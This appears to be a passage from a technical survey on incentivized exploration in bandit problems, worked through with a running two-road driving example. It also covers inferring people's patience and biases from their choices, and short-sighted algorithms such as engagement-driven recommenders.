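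No such rule works in the two-arm example. Everyone knows that the safe road gives 0.3, so the first person asked to try the unknown road knows that the app has no new information. She refuses, and by the same reasoning so does everyone after her. For independent arms, a recommendation can succeed only if the familiar arm might turn out worse than the new arm's expected reward.

Suppose instead that the old road has a 40% chance of giving 0 every time and a 60% chance of giving 0.5 every time, so its expected reward is still 0.3. The new road still has a 10% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives 0. The first driver takes the old road, and only the app receives the result.

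If the old road gave 0, the app recommends the new one to the second driver. If it gave 0.5, the app still recommends the new road one time in six. A driver who receives this recommendation can't tell which case she is in. The new road is better by an expected 0.1 in the first case and worse by 0.4 in the second, and weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × (1/6) × 0.4 = 0.

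She breaks even by following the recommendation, and we assume she follows it when indifferent. Four out of five such recommendations serve her own interest, and the other is exploration, which she can't distinguish from the rest. If the app sent people to explore any more often, she would refuse every recommendation of the new road.

The app can hide more exploration as time goes on. The third driver knows that the app may recommend the new road because somebody has already found that it gives 1. Repeating the calculation for each driver gives:

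| Driver | Chance that the app sends her to explore if the old road gives 0.5 and nobody has tried the new one | Chance that somebody has tried the new road after her trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 61% |
| 4 | 33% | 74% |
| 5 | 55% | 88% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

If the app published every result, drivers would try the new road only if the old one gave 0, and the chance would stay at 40% forever. Over 1,000 drivers, expected regret would be about 30 with full publication and about 0.4 with hidden exploration.

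Early drivers give up some expected reward because the app uses its information to get them to explore, not to improve their own results. With full information, the second driver would expect 0.34, but under the app's rule she expects 0.30, the same as if she had no app.

### The price of incentives

Slivkins also gives a general recipe for arms with noisy rewards. After some initial pulls of the familiar arm, the app follows an ordinary bandit algorithm with a small probability ε and otherwise recommends the arm that looks best on the results of earlier exploration. Let G be the new arm's expected advantage over the familiar arm, given what the app knows after the initial pulls. The rule is incentive-compatible if

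ε < ⅓ · E[max(G, 0)].

In the example with the old and new roads, the right-hand side is 0.04/3, so the app could explore in about one round in 75. The regret bound is up to 1/ε times the bound for the algorithm inside, plus the initial pulls. Slivkins calls such factors the price of incentives, and they can be arbitrarily large.

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, show that the app can avoid this multiplication. They prove that Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible once the app has enough initial data. For independent arms, it is sufficient to have

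N = C · ln(1/δ)/ε²

pulls of each, where C is a constant. Here ε is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] for any two arms i and j, and δ is the smallest probability that any given arm is the best. After that, every recommendation is worth following, so the price of incentives is only the cost of collecting the initial data. If all arms have the same expected reward at the start, no initial data is necessary.

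The number of pulls depends heavily on how sure people are of their beliefs. Suppose they expect 0.6 from one road and 0.5 from another, with normally distributed uncertainty about each mean. When the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the formula requires almost 2,000 times as many pulls. It takes much more evidence to convince a confident driver that the app has a good reason to recommend the road she ranks lower.

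Collecting this data is hard too, since the first drivers must also want to follow the recommendations. Sellke and Slivkins's method starts with a tiny probability of exploration and increases it exponentially, because each exploratory pull makes later recommendations more informative, as in the table above. The number of rounds needed typically grows as a power of the number of arms but exponentially with the strength of people's beliefs. The switch to Thompson sampling must also be scheduled in advance. If the app switched as soon as it had enough data, people could infer something about the results from the timing and refuse the recommendations.

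Alternatively, the app can pay people for the initial data. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) points out that the total payment then doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T, whereas earlier schemes that paid throughout had bounds of order √T. In the two-arm example, where information alone fails, a single payment of 0.2 is enough.

Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, warn that regulatory or ethical rules may limit such payments. A clinic, for instance, might not be allowed to pay patients to try a drug that looks worse. Without payments, the number of rounds needed to collect initial data can grow exponentially with the number of features each option has. Schiffer and Sellke avoid this growth when people can adjust every feature smoothly. A little new information then shifts the best-looking option slightly, and the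 algorithm can enlarge that shift step by step. When people must choose from a fixed list, the same information may leave the best-looking option unchanged.

### Showing people part of the record

Following a recommendation without evidence takes a lot of trust. People may dislike such advice, or resent being singled out to explore. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) therefore let the platform show each person the choices and results of some earlier users.

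Two rules let a person trust this partial record without having to work out the platform's motives. The platform decides whose results she will see before any results come in, so it cannot select data that makes an arm look good. And if she sees somebody's result, she also sees everything that person saw.

In the simplest version, early users form separate focus groups. Members see only their own group's results, and later users see every group's results. If each group has a 21% chance of settling on the worse road, roughly as in the earlier example of greedy choice, the chance that ten separate groups all do so is about 2 in 10 million.

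This version explores a fixed amount no matter how clear the results are, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). Immorlica and colleagues improve on it by adding users who each see the pooled results of several groups. If one arm is much better, it leads in every pool and these users all choose it. If the arms are close, different arms lead in different pools by chance, so both get more pulls when the platform needs more data. With enough levels of such users, regret grows as √T, the best possible rate. For a million users, the two rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

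The method tolerates different priors, inexact calculations and many biases, as long as people's estimates fall within a confidence interval around each arm's average. But it relies on chance results to send different groups to different arms, so it fails in the two-arm example, where every group would stay on the safe road.

### Do people need to share the app's beliefs?

Slivkins acknowledges that the standard model makes strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same correct prior, know the app's rule, and believe that the app will stick to it. Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions.

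Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, allow people to hold different and even wrong beliefs that the app doesn't know, and allow rewards to change over time. But they assume that people are unsure of their exact place in the queue. For example, someone may know that she is the 113,000th user, give or take 500.

The guarantee depends on swap regret, the most that an algorithm could have gained by replacing every recommendation of one arm with another arm, such as the motorway whenever it recommended the back road. Let D(t) be the probability that a user gives to being in place t, Iₜ the arm recommended there and uₜ(a) the reward of arm a. Her weighted version of swap regret is

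max over φ of Σ D(t) · (uₜ(φ(Iₜ)) − uₜ(Iₜ)),

where φ is any rule for swapping arms.

Suppose an app recommends the back road 50 times. In 40 cases that road is better by 0.1, and in the other 10 it is worse by 0.2 because the app is exploring. A user who knew she was one of the 10 would refuse, but one who is equally likely to be any of the 50 gains 0.04 on average by following the recommendation. If weighted swap regret is close to zero, no user can expect to gain much by ignoring her recommendations. Existing bandit algorithms can achieve this for many different beliefs that users might hold about their place in the order, as long as each belief is spread over many more than √T places. Users must also think that each arm has a reasonable chance of being best and that mean rewards change only slowly.

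Uncertainty about one's place can even make information work in the two-arm example. Suppose the app sends the first of N drivers down the unknown road and from then on recommends the better road. If the unknown road is bad, one driver receives a recommendation to take it, and if it is good, all N do. A driver who could be in any place and receives this recommendation expects a reward of

0.1N/(0.1N + 0.9),

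which is more than 0.3 if N is at least 4. The trial also became worthwhile for one patient person at four rounds. Since the driver might be anyone in the group, she weighs the trial's costs and benefits as the group would. This fails if she can tell that she is first, perhaps because the road has no reviews.

In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) study people who have information the app doesn't know they have, such as a traffic report on the radio. In their example, the old road's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the new road has a 40% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives 0. Each driver has a 50% chance of having seen all earlier results without the app knowing.

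If the old road turns out to give more than 0.4, an informed driver will refuse to try the new one, so the app can't make an exploratory recommendation that every driver would want to follow. If every recommendation had to be one that all drivers would want to follow, the app would never explore in these cases and would lose an expected 0.07 a round. Chakarov and colleagues drop this requirement. The app hides exploration as before, informed drivers ignore the recommendation, and eventually an uninformed driver follows it. But if every driver has seen the full history, no message can get anyone to explore.

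In this model, people may choose any option that isn't dominated. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation they consider possible and better in at least one. This allows for different priors and any way of breaking ties. The results are proved for particular examples, though, and may no longer hold if the setup changes slightly. Chakarov and colleagues also construct a case in which exploration succeeds if people always switch to a better option but fails if they may ignore small improvements. Many participants in the laboratory experiments were similarly reluctant to switch arms.

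In both papers, people must still trust that the app follows its announced rule, or at least that the rule keeps regret low.

### When the same person comes back

Most of this research assumes a stream of visitors who each choose once. The problem changes in several ways when the same person chooses repeatedly, such as a commuter who uses the same app every morning.

Controlling information has much less effect if she is the only user, because she has seen every result that the app has seen and knows how many trips she has made. If she has found that the old road gives 0.5, no recommendation can change her mind. The same is true when every driver has seen the full history. The app can still use what it learns from other drivers or from traffic sensors, but only where their results also apply to her.

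Payments can become smaller, as they do for the driver with γ = 0.5, but she can now also bargain. If the app offers 0.13 every day, she gains nothing by waiting. But she will refuse 0.13 today if she expects that refusing will bring a higher offer tomorrow. She would refuse even 0.2 if she expected more than 0.27 tomorrow.

Shi and colleagues prevent this with a "take-or-ban" rule. The bonus is always 1, the highest reward possible in a single round, and anyone who turns it down never receives another offer. This works well when the company has many users and can do without any one of them. But if an app has only one driver, carrying out the threat would mean giving up a trial that is still worth paying for, so she might not believe it.

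The bonus needed to make a driver with present bias explore depends on when it is available. The naive driver with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 keeps planning to try the unknown road tomorrow. If she values money as soon as she receives it, and the same bonus is available every day, it has to be at least 0.14 to make her go today. If the bonus is available only today, 0.08 is enough, because she would lose it by waiting.

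Neither study of learning agents covers a driver with γ = 0.5. Shi and colleagues' agents weight every round equally, while Liu and Ratliff's agent returns every round but considers only the current one. A driver between these extremes would explore less on her own than Shi and colleagues assume, and unlike Liu and Ratliff's agent, she might turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one.

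## What can an algorithm infer from a short-sighted person's choices?

How much an app has to pay a driver to explore depends on her patience, but her refusals alone don't show how patient she is. Suppose the safe road gives 0.3 and two drivers turn down the unknown road. The first is impatient, with γ = 0.5, and correctly believes that the unknown road has a 10% chance of being good, so its Gittins index for her is 0.18. The second has γ = 0.9 but is too pessimistic and puts the chance at only 4%, which gives an index of 0.29. Telling the second driver the true odds would raise the index for her to 0.53, so the app would have to pay only the first driver.

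### Telling impatience from pessimism

The app could vary the safe payoff. At 0.25, the pessimist tries the unknown road and the impatient driver still refuses. This works for these two drivers but not for every pair. A driver with discount factor γ has an index of s if she puts the chance of a good road at

ψ = s(1 − γ)/(1 − γs).

A driver with γ = 0.9 who puts the chance at about 2.2% therefore has the same index as the impatient driver, so the two would make the same choice at every safe payoff. Varying that payoff measures only the index, which depends on both patience and belief.

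Other kinds of choice can separate them. The table gives the sure payoff below which each driver picks the alternative:

| Alternative to the sure payoff | Impatient (γ = 0.5, chance 10%) | Pessimistic (γ = 0.9, chance 2.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown road, with no end date | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The unknown road, on her last trip | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The unknown road, with two trips left | 0.14 | 0.04 |
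| The unknown road, once she accepts that the chance is 10% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| A certain reward of 1 in the next round | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On her last trip, a driver can't use what she learns, so her patience has no effect and her threshold equals her belief, ψ. If her threshold with two trips left is s₂, the app can then calculate her patience:

γ = (s₂ − ψ)/(ψ(1 − s₂)).

The choice in the last row doesn't involve the unknown road, so her beliefs about that road can't affect her answer. The reward has to be something she experiences on the day, such as a faster trip, rather than money, which she could save or borrow.

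Even the last trip doesn't measure belief perfectly. A driver who expects 0.1 from the unknown road, but subtracts 0.08 because they dislike unfamiliar roads, would have the same threshold on that trip as the pessimist.

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate patience from everyday decisions. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from an older result that, without further assumptions, any discount factor can fit a person's choices, because the researcher can change what the person is assumed to value. Many researchers therefore fix the discount factor at a value such as 0.95. Others look for a change that affects future rewards but not the current one. A higher resale price for a textbook, for example, makes buying it more attractive without making it more useful this term.

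Abbring and Daljord prove that a person's response to a change that affects only future rewards generally narrows their discount factor, γ, to a finite set of values, but not always to one. Suppose a change to the traffic lights will make a road better by 1 tomorrow and worse by 1 the day after. To a driver deciding today, the change is worth γ − γ², which is 0.09 whether γ is 0.1 or 0.9. A second change with different timing could rule out one of these values. The method also assumes that people's expectations are correct, so it would wrongly attribute a pessimist's choices to different patience or tastes.

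Present bias is harder still to measure. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated people, who foresee their own bias. They find that choice data can give a precise estimate of the product βδ but much less precise estimates of β and δ separately, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects on behaviour. They suggest looking instead for preference reversals, or for people willing to restrict their own future choices. A related test is the today-only offer of the unknown road, which separated a naive present-biased driver from a consistently impatient one.

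### A robot that sees only requests

So far, the app has had access to the safe road's reward. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a person requests arms and a robot decides which to pull. Only the person sees the rewards, so the robot has to infer the best arm from her requests.

Inference is easy if the person already knows the best arm and requests it more often than any other. The robot can pull the arm she has requested most often, and its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts.

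The same rule can fail forever if the person is still learning. Suppose a driver knows that a familiar road has a success rate of 0.5 but doesn't know that a new road has a rate of 0.7. She is greedy and tries the new road first. The trip fails with probability 0.3. If it does, the new road's average is 0 and she requests the familiar one. If the robot settles ties in favour of her latest request, it takes the familiar road too. She then learns nothing more about the new road, so neither she nor the robot ever goes back to it. This case alone adds 0.06 to expected regret in every later round.

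The robot can avoid this trap by exploring for her. It pulls each arm on a schedule of increasingly rare test rounds, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most often. If the tests of one arm come in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, that arm gets 10 test pulls in the first 1,000 rounds and 20 in the first million. Her running average of each arm's rewards eventually becomes accurate, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers any noisily greedy person, meaning someone who requests the arm with the highest average so far more often than any other.

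Even a fully myopic person can reach the best arm with the algorithm's help, but she has to accept test pulls that she would not have chosen. Her myopia makes her easier to understand. She never requests an arm just to learn about it, so apart from errors, her requests show which arm looks best to her.

A person who plays badly alone can be ideal for a robot to assist. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and she follows win-stay-lose-shift, switching arms after every failure. Alone, she chooses the better arm only 62.5% of the time and loses an average of 0.075 per round compared with always choosing it, however long she plays. When a robot pulls the arms for her, each request reveals the last reward. If she asks for the arm the robot has just pulled, the reward was 1, and if she asks for the other, it was 0. The robot then knows everything she has seen and can follow the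 best possible bandit strategy. This requires the robot to be free to ignore her requests, so her rule is less useful in variants where her own choices take effect.

A robot's success is limited by how much the requests reveal. Suppose each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f. Her requests up to then must contain at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

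bits of information about which arm is best, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For 16 arms and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 2.6 bits. A driver who requests the same road every morning out of habit provides none, and the bound then implies that the robot picks a wrong road at least 75% of the time. With only two arms, the formula never gives a positive number, so it sets no limit.

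### What happens when the robot assumes the wrong rule

The researchers simulated this arrangement with four arms, 50 rounds and rewards of 1 or 0. The simulated people followed various learning rules, and a neural network was trained to assist each one. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best player without help, who used the Gittins index.

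Regret with help was lower when a player's first five requests contained more information about the best arm, with a correlation of −0.82 across 12 rules. Most of these rules were versions of ε-greedy or Thompson sampling, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be from 12 unrelated rules.

The researchers also paired each player with robots trained to assist a different player. The table shows how much the robot changed total reward over the 50 rounds, for each rule it assumed the player followed. The upper credible limit rule is Reverdy and colleagues' model of human choice.

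| Person's actual rule | Correct rule assumed | ε-greedy assumed | Gittins index assumed | Robot assumes she knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

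A robot that assumed the person was ε-greedy helped all four of the weaker players, while one that assumed the person followed the Gittins index harmed three of them. The player who did follow the Gittins index was already close to optimal, and even the robot trained for her made her slightly worse off because its training was imperfect.

In these simulations, the Gittins player always had γ = 0.9, and no robot was wrong about her discount factor. The two-arm example suggests what such a mistake could do. If a robot assumes γ = 0.9 and sees a driver refuse the unknown road at a safe payoff of 0.3, it will conclude that she puts the chance of a good road below about 4%. If she actually has γ = 0.5, she may believe the chance is 10%, or even 17%. A robot that relied on this inferred belief could then abandon a road worth testing.

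### Learning from the way a person explores

An observer who can't influence the choices faces the inverse bandit problem, which is to estimate each arm's mean reward from the sequence of pulls alone. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that someone who is still learning can reveal more than an expert. An expert always pulls the best arm, so her choices show only that the other arms are worse, while a learner's choices can also show how much worse they are.

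Suppose a driver follows the UCB rule for 1,000 trips and takes the back road 150 times. UCB keeps the scores of the two roads roughly equal, so the motorway's higher average reward must make up for its smaller uncertainty bonus. The gap between the bonuses is about 0.18, so the motorway's average reward is higher by about that much. If she had taken the back road only 60 times, the difference would be about 0.36.

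The calculation requires knowing her rule. If her bonuses were half as large as assumed, 150 trips would imply a difference of only 0.09. An observer who doesn't know how much she likes to explore can't tell whether she took the back road so often out of curiosity or because it was nearly as good.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for any rule and any method of estimation. If a person is expected to pull an inferior arm n times, then for some bandits the average error in estimating that arm's mean reward is at least

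(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1).

A person who explores less reveals less about how good the options are. If a greedy driver never tries the back road, her choices show an observer how that road looks to her but give no evidence of its true quality. Exploring more doesn't always help, though. If a driver tries roads at random for a fixed number of trips and then settles on the best, her choices show which road she preferred but not by how much.

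Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover a person's beliefs instead of the true rewards. They consider people who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their estimates and uncertainty. In one version, a person picks arm a with probability

q(a) = Φ((m(a) − κ)/s(a)),

where m(a) is her estimate of the arm's mean reward and s(a) is her uncertainty about it. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate s(a) from the number of pulls, given how uncertain she was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. Knowing q(a) as well then reveals the differences between her estimates.

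For example, if she has an uncertainty of 0.1 about each of two roads and takes the better-looking one 84% of the time, her estimates for them must differ by about 0.20. An error of half a percentage point in the 84% hardly changes this figure. But if she takes that road 99.9% of the time, the difference is 0.62, and mistaking 99.9% for 99.5% would lower it to 0.52. Once she has settled on one road, very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour, so Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds in which she is still exploring.

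Knowing a person's beliefs would help separate pessimism from impatience. But the choice rule has no discount factor, so if a driver avoided a road because she was impatient, the method would infer that she had a low estimate of it.

### When short-sightedness helps the observer

An observer who knows the form of a person's short-sightedness may learn more from her choices than from a patient person's. Suppose an app knows that a driver gives an unknown road a 10% chance of being good, but not whether the safe road is worth 0.15 or 0.3 to her. If she is patient (γ = 0.9), she tries the unknown road in either case, so the app learns nothing about the safe road's value from her choice. If she is short-sighted (γ = 0.5), she tries it only when the safe road is worth 0.15, so the app can infer the value. But if the possible values are 0.3 and 0.6, the app can tell them apart only if the driver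 is patient.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. An observer had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had, and was scored by log loss, which is lower when the observer gives the true answer a higher probability. Giving all four sets equal probability scores about 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.383, so the observer learned almost nothing. When she planned three steps ahead, it was 0.690, about the same as narrowing four possibilities to two. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever she preferred, while the short-sighted one left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

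In this test, the observer's model correctly included how far ahead she planned. In other simulations, Chan and colleagues had the observer treat systematically biased people as rational apart from random errors, and its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had made no inference at all. A roughly correct model of the bias avoided much of this error. For example, treating a person with a short horizon as someone with a low discount factor, or the other way round, worked better than assuming only random errors.

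### Learning a person's bias from data

An observer who doesn't know the bias can try to infer it together with the person's preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a Bayesian model that gives more weight to the combinations of preferences, false beliefs and degrees of hyperbolic discounting that better explain the person's choices.

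In one test, a simulated person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the trip to the cafe, she took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop. A model that allowed for time inconsistency assigned a 59% probability to the explanation that she preferred the cafe and had twice given in to temptation. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show that most people would agree.

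Human observers also confuse temptation with false beliefs. When observers knew that the person had accurate information and had gone to the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for a detour to the donut shop. Other observers, who lacked this background, more often attributed similar behaviour to false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, warn against assuming a particular bias in advance. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic about the work, but an algorithm that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

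They tried to avoid this by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. It learned from 8,000 examples of simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. This requires the person to plan in the same way in similar tasks. The algorithm also needs either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that she plans fairly well. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

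| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal planning | Network learns her planning, some rewards known | Network learns her planning, no rewards known | Exact calculation assumes optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| The same, with random errors | 52.8% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Short planning horizon | 82.8% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
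| The same, with random errors | 77.7% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |

When people made no random errors, an exact calculation that wrongly assumed they planned optimally did better than a network that had learned how they plan. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. When people did make random errors, the learned model did much better than the exact calculation if some rewards were known, though the fairest comparison would be with an exact calculation that also allowed for errors.

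When the person had a short horizon and made no errors, learning how she plans worked no better than assuming that she plans optimally. She heads for whatever reward is close, so her path may reveal little about the rewards she can't see, whichever model the observer uses.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

More observations can reduce the effect of random errors but can't remove every ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences if the observer makes no assumptions about how the person turns preferences into choices.

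A driver who always chooses the safe road may like its reliability. She may instead follow a fixed routine and not care about any outcome, or she may want to arrive as late as possible and be very bad at choosing roads that achieve this. She may also be fully myopic and get a reward of 1 from whatever action she takes. This last explanation fits any behaviour, including the most careful long-term planning.

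Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the routine and the made-up reward are among the simplest. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer has to add normative assumptions, which observation alone can't justify. For example, a laboratory study of bandits usually assumes that participants want to earn more money, a reasonable assumption that their choices among the arms don't prove.

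Even an algorithm that knows exactly how a person discounts can't always infer what she values from her choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, working out in the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit in the step after that is 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth 1 at the start, but once she is at the gym, working out is worth −16 + 15 = −1. If she sticks to her first plan, she joins and exercises. If she is naive, she joins but goes home without exercising. If she is sophisticated, she never joins, which is also what someone who doesn't care about fitness would do.

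Skalse and Abate then suppose that the observer knows how she discounts and plans, and has unlimited data on her choices. In almost any task with a limited number of steps, the observer still can't work out what she would do with a different discount function if that function changes the next step's weight relative to the current one.

The app can't tell from an impatient driver's choices whether a more patient version of her would take a new road. Suppose the road brings an unpleasant trip today and a benefit tomorrow, and the app doesn't know how large either is to her. If her discount factor is γ = 0.5, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.8 are together worth −0.1, the same as a cost of 0.1 and no benefit. She behaves the same way in both cases, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. With γ = 0.9, the first case would be worth 0.62 and the second still −0.1, so she would be better off taking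 the road only in the first case.

A second driver with the same rewards but γ = 0.9 could provide the missing information. The app could infer the two drivers' discounted values for the road, −0.1 and 0.62, from how often each driver took it by mistake or turned it down. Only an immediate loss of 1 and a later benefit of 1.8 fit both values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) cites earlier proofs that observing several people with the same rewards and different, known discount factors can identify those rewards up to a constant. It studies the harder case in which the observer doesn't know the discount factors. Both cases require a reason to assume that the drivers differ only in their patience.

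## What if the algorithm is the short-sighted one?

So far the person has mostly been the impatient one, but the algorithm can also be short-sighted. A driver may expect to live in a city for ten years, while the designers of her navigation app reward it only for making today's trip short. A doctor will read test results for the rest of her career, while her hospital may judge the software that helps her by this month's diagnoses.

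### What an impatient algorithm fails to teach

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* models an algorithm that chooses which facts a person considers when making a prediction. For example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection from the tests the algorithm selects.

The true risk is y = c + Σ aᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the result of test i and aᵢ is the weight it deserves. The results are independent and scaled to have the same spread, so a test with a larger weight is more informative. The doctor knows the constant c, but she gives test i a weight of hᵢ instead of aᵢ. If she sees a set A of tests, her average squared error is

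error(A) = Σ aᵢ² (over the tests left out) + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² (over the tests in A).

Leaving out a test loses its information, while including it adds the error from misreading it.

She learns only about the tests she uses. After m uses of test i, the squared misreading has fallen to φ(m)(aᵢ − hᵢ)², where φ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The algorithm knows the true weights, her weights and φ. In each round t, it selects a set Aₜ of at most k tests to minimise

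Σ δᵗ · error(Aₜ), summed over rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The discount factor δ is the algorithm's patience, which is up to whoever deploys it.

Suppose three tests deserve weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. She reads the second test perfectly and the third fairly well, but greatly overrates the first. The table assumes that a single use teaches her a test's true weight:

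| Tests shown | Error in the first round | Error in every later round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 |
| First and second | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should hide the most informative test, because the doctor misreads it and that does more harm than the test does good. But if the algorithm always hides that test, she never learns to read it, and the error stays at 0.09.

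Showing all three tests adds 0.2525 − 0.0925 = 0.16 to the error in the first round and saves 0.09 in every later round. The later rounds have a total weight of δ/(1 − δ), so teaching pays if

0.09 · δ/(1 − δ) > 0.16, which means δ > 0.64.

If the algorithm weights every round equally, teaching is worthwhile once there are at least three patients. The lesson makes only the first patient worse off, and the later ones benefit.

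Slower learning raises the threshold. If each use multiplies her misreading by w, then φ(m) = w²ᵐ, and showing test i reduces the total discounted error if

aᵢ²/(1 − δ) > (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/(1 − δw²).

For the first test, this requires a δ above about 0.70 if each use halves the misreading, and above 0.90 if each use removes only a tenth of it.

The model gives the doctor no discount factor, but we can add one. Suppose she learns from a single use and has γ = 0.9, while the algorithm has δ = 0.5. Under the algorithm's discount factor, the average error per round is 0.091 with two tests and 0.126 with all three, so it hides the first test. Under hers, the averages are 0.090 and 0.025, so hiding the test more than triples her error. She might do better without any help, because she believes all three tests are informative. If she could order them freely, she would use the first one, misread it once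 and learn.

The paper proves that the best policy always selects the same set of tests, provided that no two tests deserve the same weight. So it is never best to begin with the easy tests and introduce the hard one later. Using the easy tests teaches her nothing about the hard one, so waiting doesn't make it easier to learn and only postpones the benefit. Once she starts using the hard test, her misreading of it keeps shrinking, so the algorithm has no reason to withdraw it.

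A more patient algorithm selects a more informative set, measured by the sum of aᵢ² over the selected tests. Once δ passes some threshold below 1, it selects the most informative set that the limit k allows. Suppose it can show only one of two tests. The first should have a weight of 1, but the doctor reads it backwards and gives it −0.5. The second should have a weight of 0.4, and she gives it 0.75. If she learns from one use, the algorithm should choose the first test when δ is above about 0.6, even though that test would at first make her predictions much worse than no test would.

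For a given δ, the algorithm also shows a more informative set to a person who learns faster. If it overestimates how fast she learns, trying to teach her can do harm. With δ = 0.8 and a doctor who learns from one use, showing the first of the three tests reduces total discounted error by 0.20. If each use actually removes only a tenth of her misreading, showing it increases that error by 0.26. The algorithm's mistake in valuing a test is proportional to the square of her initial misreading, so her learning speed matters most for the tests she reads worst. The mistake does no harm if the algorithm would have selected the same tests without it.

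### When clicks stand in for what a person wants

A recommendation system can be short-sighted because of what it measures. It records a click within seconds, but it may never record whether someone is glad to have spent an evening on a site.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two conflicting selves, an impulsive one that reacts only to the current item and a forward-looking one that considers the whole visit. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the ones that count. They assume the platform wants to make the user happy but sees only how long she stays, so any harm comes from misreading her behaviour, not from a wish to profit at her expense.

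On average, an item is worth v to the forward-looking self while she is still interested, and it takes time worth W elsewhere. After each item, she wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, the item also hooks the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one whether she wants to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. A visit has an expected length of

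T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first term counts the items she wanted, and the second counts those she consumes after losing interest. The expected net value of the visit to her forward-looking self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S is negative, she foresees this and stays away. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75:

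| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Engagement, measured here by visit length, doubles as her benefit falls to zero, and then she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the content that maximises engagement always leaves her with zero net value. Real users differ, so they would probably quit at different points, making the warning less abrupt.

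The platform can't detect the problem with an experiment that compares only the length of visits. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens a visit from four items to five but lowers its value from 4 to 3. Raising q from 0.75 to 0.8 instead lengthens the visit by the same amount but raises its value from 4 to 5.

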